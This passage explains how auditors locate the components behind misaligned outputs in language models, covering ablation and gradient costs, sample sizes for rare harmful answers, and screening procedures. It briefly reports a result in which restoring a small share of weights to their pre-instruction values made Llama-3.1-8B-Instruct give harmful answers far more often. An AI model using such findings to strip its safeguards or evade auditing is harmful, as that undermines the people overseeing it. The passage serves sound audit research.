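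A steerable endpoint would let auditors perturb the model using only forward passes, but auditors couldn't use it to search for unknown components if the developer chose which signals they could suppress. After an incident, the developer is usually best placed to run a full search. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* gives the developer as its typical white-box investigator and an outside regulator as its typical black-box one. A business that uses another company's model typically has logs, system prompts and records of tool calls, which can show what happened but not which heads or neurons caused it.

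### Sweeping two million latents

An auditor with full access might want to score the two million latents in OpenAI's study of misaligned answers. Ablating each latent separately on the 70 answers would take 140 million forward passes, while the gradient estimate needs 70 forward and backward passes. At half a second per forward pass on one processor, the ablations would take 2.2 years and the gradient estimate less than two minutes. A developer with 1,000 spare processors could finish the ablations in about 19 hours, but an outside evaluator with one machine and one week could not finish them.

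The latents are at a middle layer, and ablating one leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The auditor can therefore roughly halve the work of the sweep by saving the activations at that layer and restarting each pass from there.

Sparsity reduces the computation even more. If the autoencoder activates 50 latents per token, a 100-token prompt activates at most 5,000 of the two million latents. Inactive latents are already zero, so ablating them has exactly zero effect and the auditor can skip those forward passes. Ablating only the active latents takes at most 350,000 passes for all 70 answers, or about two days on one processor.

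The shortcut does not work for the kind of ablation that Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimated. Even an inactive latent can have an effect in that kind of ablation, so the auditor would have to test all two million directions.

### Counting a rare output

The sweep above measures changes in the probability of fixed answers. An auditor may instead want to know how often the model produces *any* harmful answer, which means sampling new answers after each ablation. If the rate falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of answers needed from each version of the model is approximately

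n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a fall from 2% to 1%, n is about 2,300, and more cautious versions of the test need 2,400 or 2,500. Testing each of the 1,024 heads in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B therefore takes roughly 2.4 million answers that the model has to write and a judge has to grade.

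All the comparisons share the same unmodified model, so if the auditor measures its rate once, very precisely, each ablated version needs only about 1,300 answers. But a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 of 1,024 heads even if none mattered. Retesting those 50 takes about 115,000 more answers, far fewer than applying a stricter test to every head.

The sweep needs many answers mainly because the behaviour is rare. Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% takes only about 80 answers per head, or about 80,000 in all. Auditors can therefore test each head directly when a model misbehaves often, as some of the models with emergent misalignment did.

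For a rare behaviour, the auditor can save most of the work by reusing the same answers for every ablation. At a rate of 2%, sampling 1,750 answers should produce about 35 harmful ones, which the auditor can pair with harmless answers to the same prompts. Ablating 1,024 heads on these 70 answers takes 71,680 forward passes, or about ten hours at half a second each, and gives exact effects on those answers without gradients. Reusing answers saves far more work than switching to gradients would when there are only about a thousand components to score, but with two million latents the auditor needs gradients or sparsity as well.

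### When the metric is a judge's grade

Backpropagation can't directly carry a useful gradient from a judge's grade of a sampled answer to the model's activations, because the model samples one discrete token at each step. A slight change to an activation usually leaves the sampled text, and therefore the grade, unchanged. Occasionally it switches one token for another, the rest of the answer changes, and the grade jumps.

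An auditor can replace the judge's grade with the log probability of fixed answers that the judge has already classified. This log probability is differentiable, and the auditor can also measure how ablation changes it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using answers that the model itself has written, because text from another source may have different causes. The disadvantage is that the probability of particular answers can change while the overall rate of harmful answers stays the same. For example, if ablating a head makes the model less likely to write one set of dangerous instructions but equally more likely to write another, the head may appear to matter a great deal.

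The auditor can partly correct for this by reweighting. Suppose n answers from the unmodified model include some that the judge graded harmful. The rate after an ablation is approximately

(1/n) × Σ P′(answer) / P(answer),

where the sum covers only the harmful answers, P is an answer's probability under the original model, and P′ is its probability after the ablation. If the ablation halves the probability of every harmful answer, the estimate falls from 2% to 1%, as it should. Harmless answers contribute nothing, so each head needs a forward pass only on the 46 or so harmful answers expected among 2,300.

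The ratio multiplies over the tokens of an answer, so it can become very small or very large. If each token's probability falls by 1%, a 300-token answer becomes only 5% as probable as before. The estimate may then depend on one or two answers. It also misses any kind of harmful answer that appears only after the ablation. Reweighting works better for short answers and small effects.

*Policy gradients*, a technique from reinforcement learning, do use the grade itself. One sampled answer's grade has no useful derivative, but the average grade over all possible answers changes smoothly with the probabilities. Its derivative is

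average over sampled answers of [grade × derivative of log P(answer)].

Each answer contributes to the estimate for every component at once, whereas direct ablation needs a new set of answers for each component.

Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka Attribution on a judge's scores for answers to harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they restored the 1% of weights it ranked highest to their values before instruction training. The model's score for harmful answers rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its accuracy on school maths problems hardly changed (81.0% before and 79.5% after). A gradient ranking based on the same judge, but without a trained mask, raised the harm score to only 59.5 and damaged the model's ability to follow instructions much more. This suggests that the auditor benefits from training on models with many components changed, and that a gradient of the judge's score is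 not enough by itself.

Policy gradients are less efficient for rare behaviours. Arora and colleagues sample a group of answers to each prompt and train only on groups whose ratings differ. With a yes-or-no judge, a harm rate of 2% and groups of eight, about 85% of groups would contain no harmful answer and so would not be used. Training would need prompts that produce the behaviour more often.

Direct ablation works with any judge's grades, but the sampling budget above makes it better for confirming a few candidates than for searching thousands of components.

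### Memory and precision

Forward-only methods also need less memory, because a forward pass can discard each layer's activations after computing the next layer. Gradient methods have to keep those activations or recompute them for the backward pass. Liu and colleagues say that gradient methods need about three times as much memory and must store numbers in 32 bits, while their own perturbation probing works with 16-bit or even 4-bit numbers. For a model with 72 billion weights, they report that perturbation probing runs on two graphics processors and estimate that integrated gradients would need 11 or more.

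These figures follow from simple arithmetic. At two bytes (16 bits) per weight, the model takes up 144 gigabytes, which fits on two processors with 80 gigabytes each. At four bytes per weight, it takes up 288 gigabytes, and tripling that gives 864 gigabytes, which requires 11 processors.

But the larger figure is probably too pessimistic. Developers routinely train models with 16-bit backward passes, and attribution to activations doesn't need derivatives for the weights, which take up much of the memory in training. Averaging over several steps doesn't require more memory, because the auditor can run the steps one after another. Gradients need more memory than a forward pass, but the gap may be much smaller than 11 to two.

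Low precision can also harm perturbation by hiding small effects, even though the method may run at any precision, as Liu and colleagues say. Exact ablation subtracts two measurements that may be almost equal. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If an ablation lowers a logit from 20 to 19.99, both values round to 20 and the effect disappears. Computing the final logits in 32 bits helps, although rounding in earlier layers still adds some noise. A gradient avoids the subtraction by estimating the small effect directly.

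Running time depends heavily on which version of a method the auditor chooses. Zhang and Wang put integrated gradients at about 25 processor-days per task for models with at least 8 billion weights, when the method follows a separate path for each component. Hanna and colleagues' version scores all the components together and takes far less time.

### Screening by gradient, then confirming by intervention

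An auditor with full access can combine the two families, using gradients to search and interventions to check. For the two million latents, the procedure might be:

1. Collect 35 harmful and 35 harmless answers to the same prompts, all written by the model under audit.
2. Score every latent by attribution patching and rank the latents by absolute value, which keeps those that restrain the behaviour.
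3. Ablate each of the 100 highest-scoring latents on all 70 answers, which takes 7,000 passes, and drop those with little exact effect.
4. Ablate the survivors together, and compare the result with several random sets of similarly active latents.
5. Sample and grade new answers with the best few candidates ablated. Five candidates need about 11,500 answers to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, plus a similar set from the unmodified model.
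6. Test whether the ablated model still does its other tasks.

Confirmation removes false positives but can't recover a component that the screen missed, whether because of saturation, cancelling paths or redundancy. Liu and colleagues' work on language choice is an example, although they screened with their two-pass score instead of a gradient. In Qwen3-4B, ablating the top 50 neurons for the choice between English and Chinese had no effect, and neither did ablating 200. But adding a single direction to the running sum at a middle layer switched the language on 99.1% of 580 prompts. Liu and colleagues think the choice happens in attention. The ablations correctly ruled out the shortlisted neurons, but they couldn't identify any attention heads because the screen had scored only neurons.

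Testing a random sample of the rejected components gives only limited reassurance. If an auditor ablates 300 rejected latents and finds no large effect, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rejected latents have one. If two million latents were rejected, that could still leave almost 20,000 with a large effect. To have an even chance of catching one particular missed latent, the auditor would have to test half of the rejected latents. Patching random groups, as Kramár and colleagues proposed, covers more latents per pass but can still miss redundant ones.

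Comparing a shortlist of latents with the whole layer can show that the shortlist is incomplete. The auditor replaces the entire running sum at the layer with its values from a matched prompt, then, in a separate pass, replaces only the shortlisted latents, all at once. If the whole replacement lowers the metric by 10 and the shortlist lowers it by 3, the shortlist doesn't account for most of the effect, and the auditor has reason to keep looking. This takes two forward passes per pair of prompts. The comparison doesn't identify the missing latents, and effects with opposite signs can cancel and hide a gap.

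If a model has a few hundred or a thousand heads, the auditor can skip the gradient screen and ablate every head individually on fixed answers. A poor gradient estimate then can't leave a head untested, but heads that can substitute for one another still need to be ablated together.
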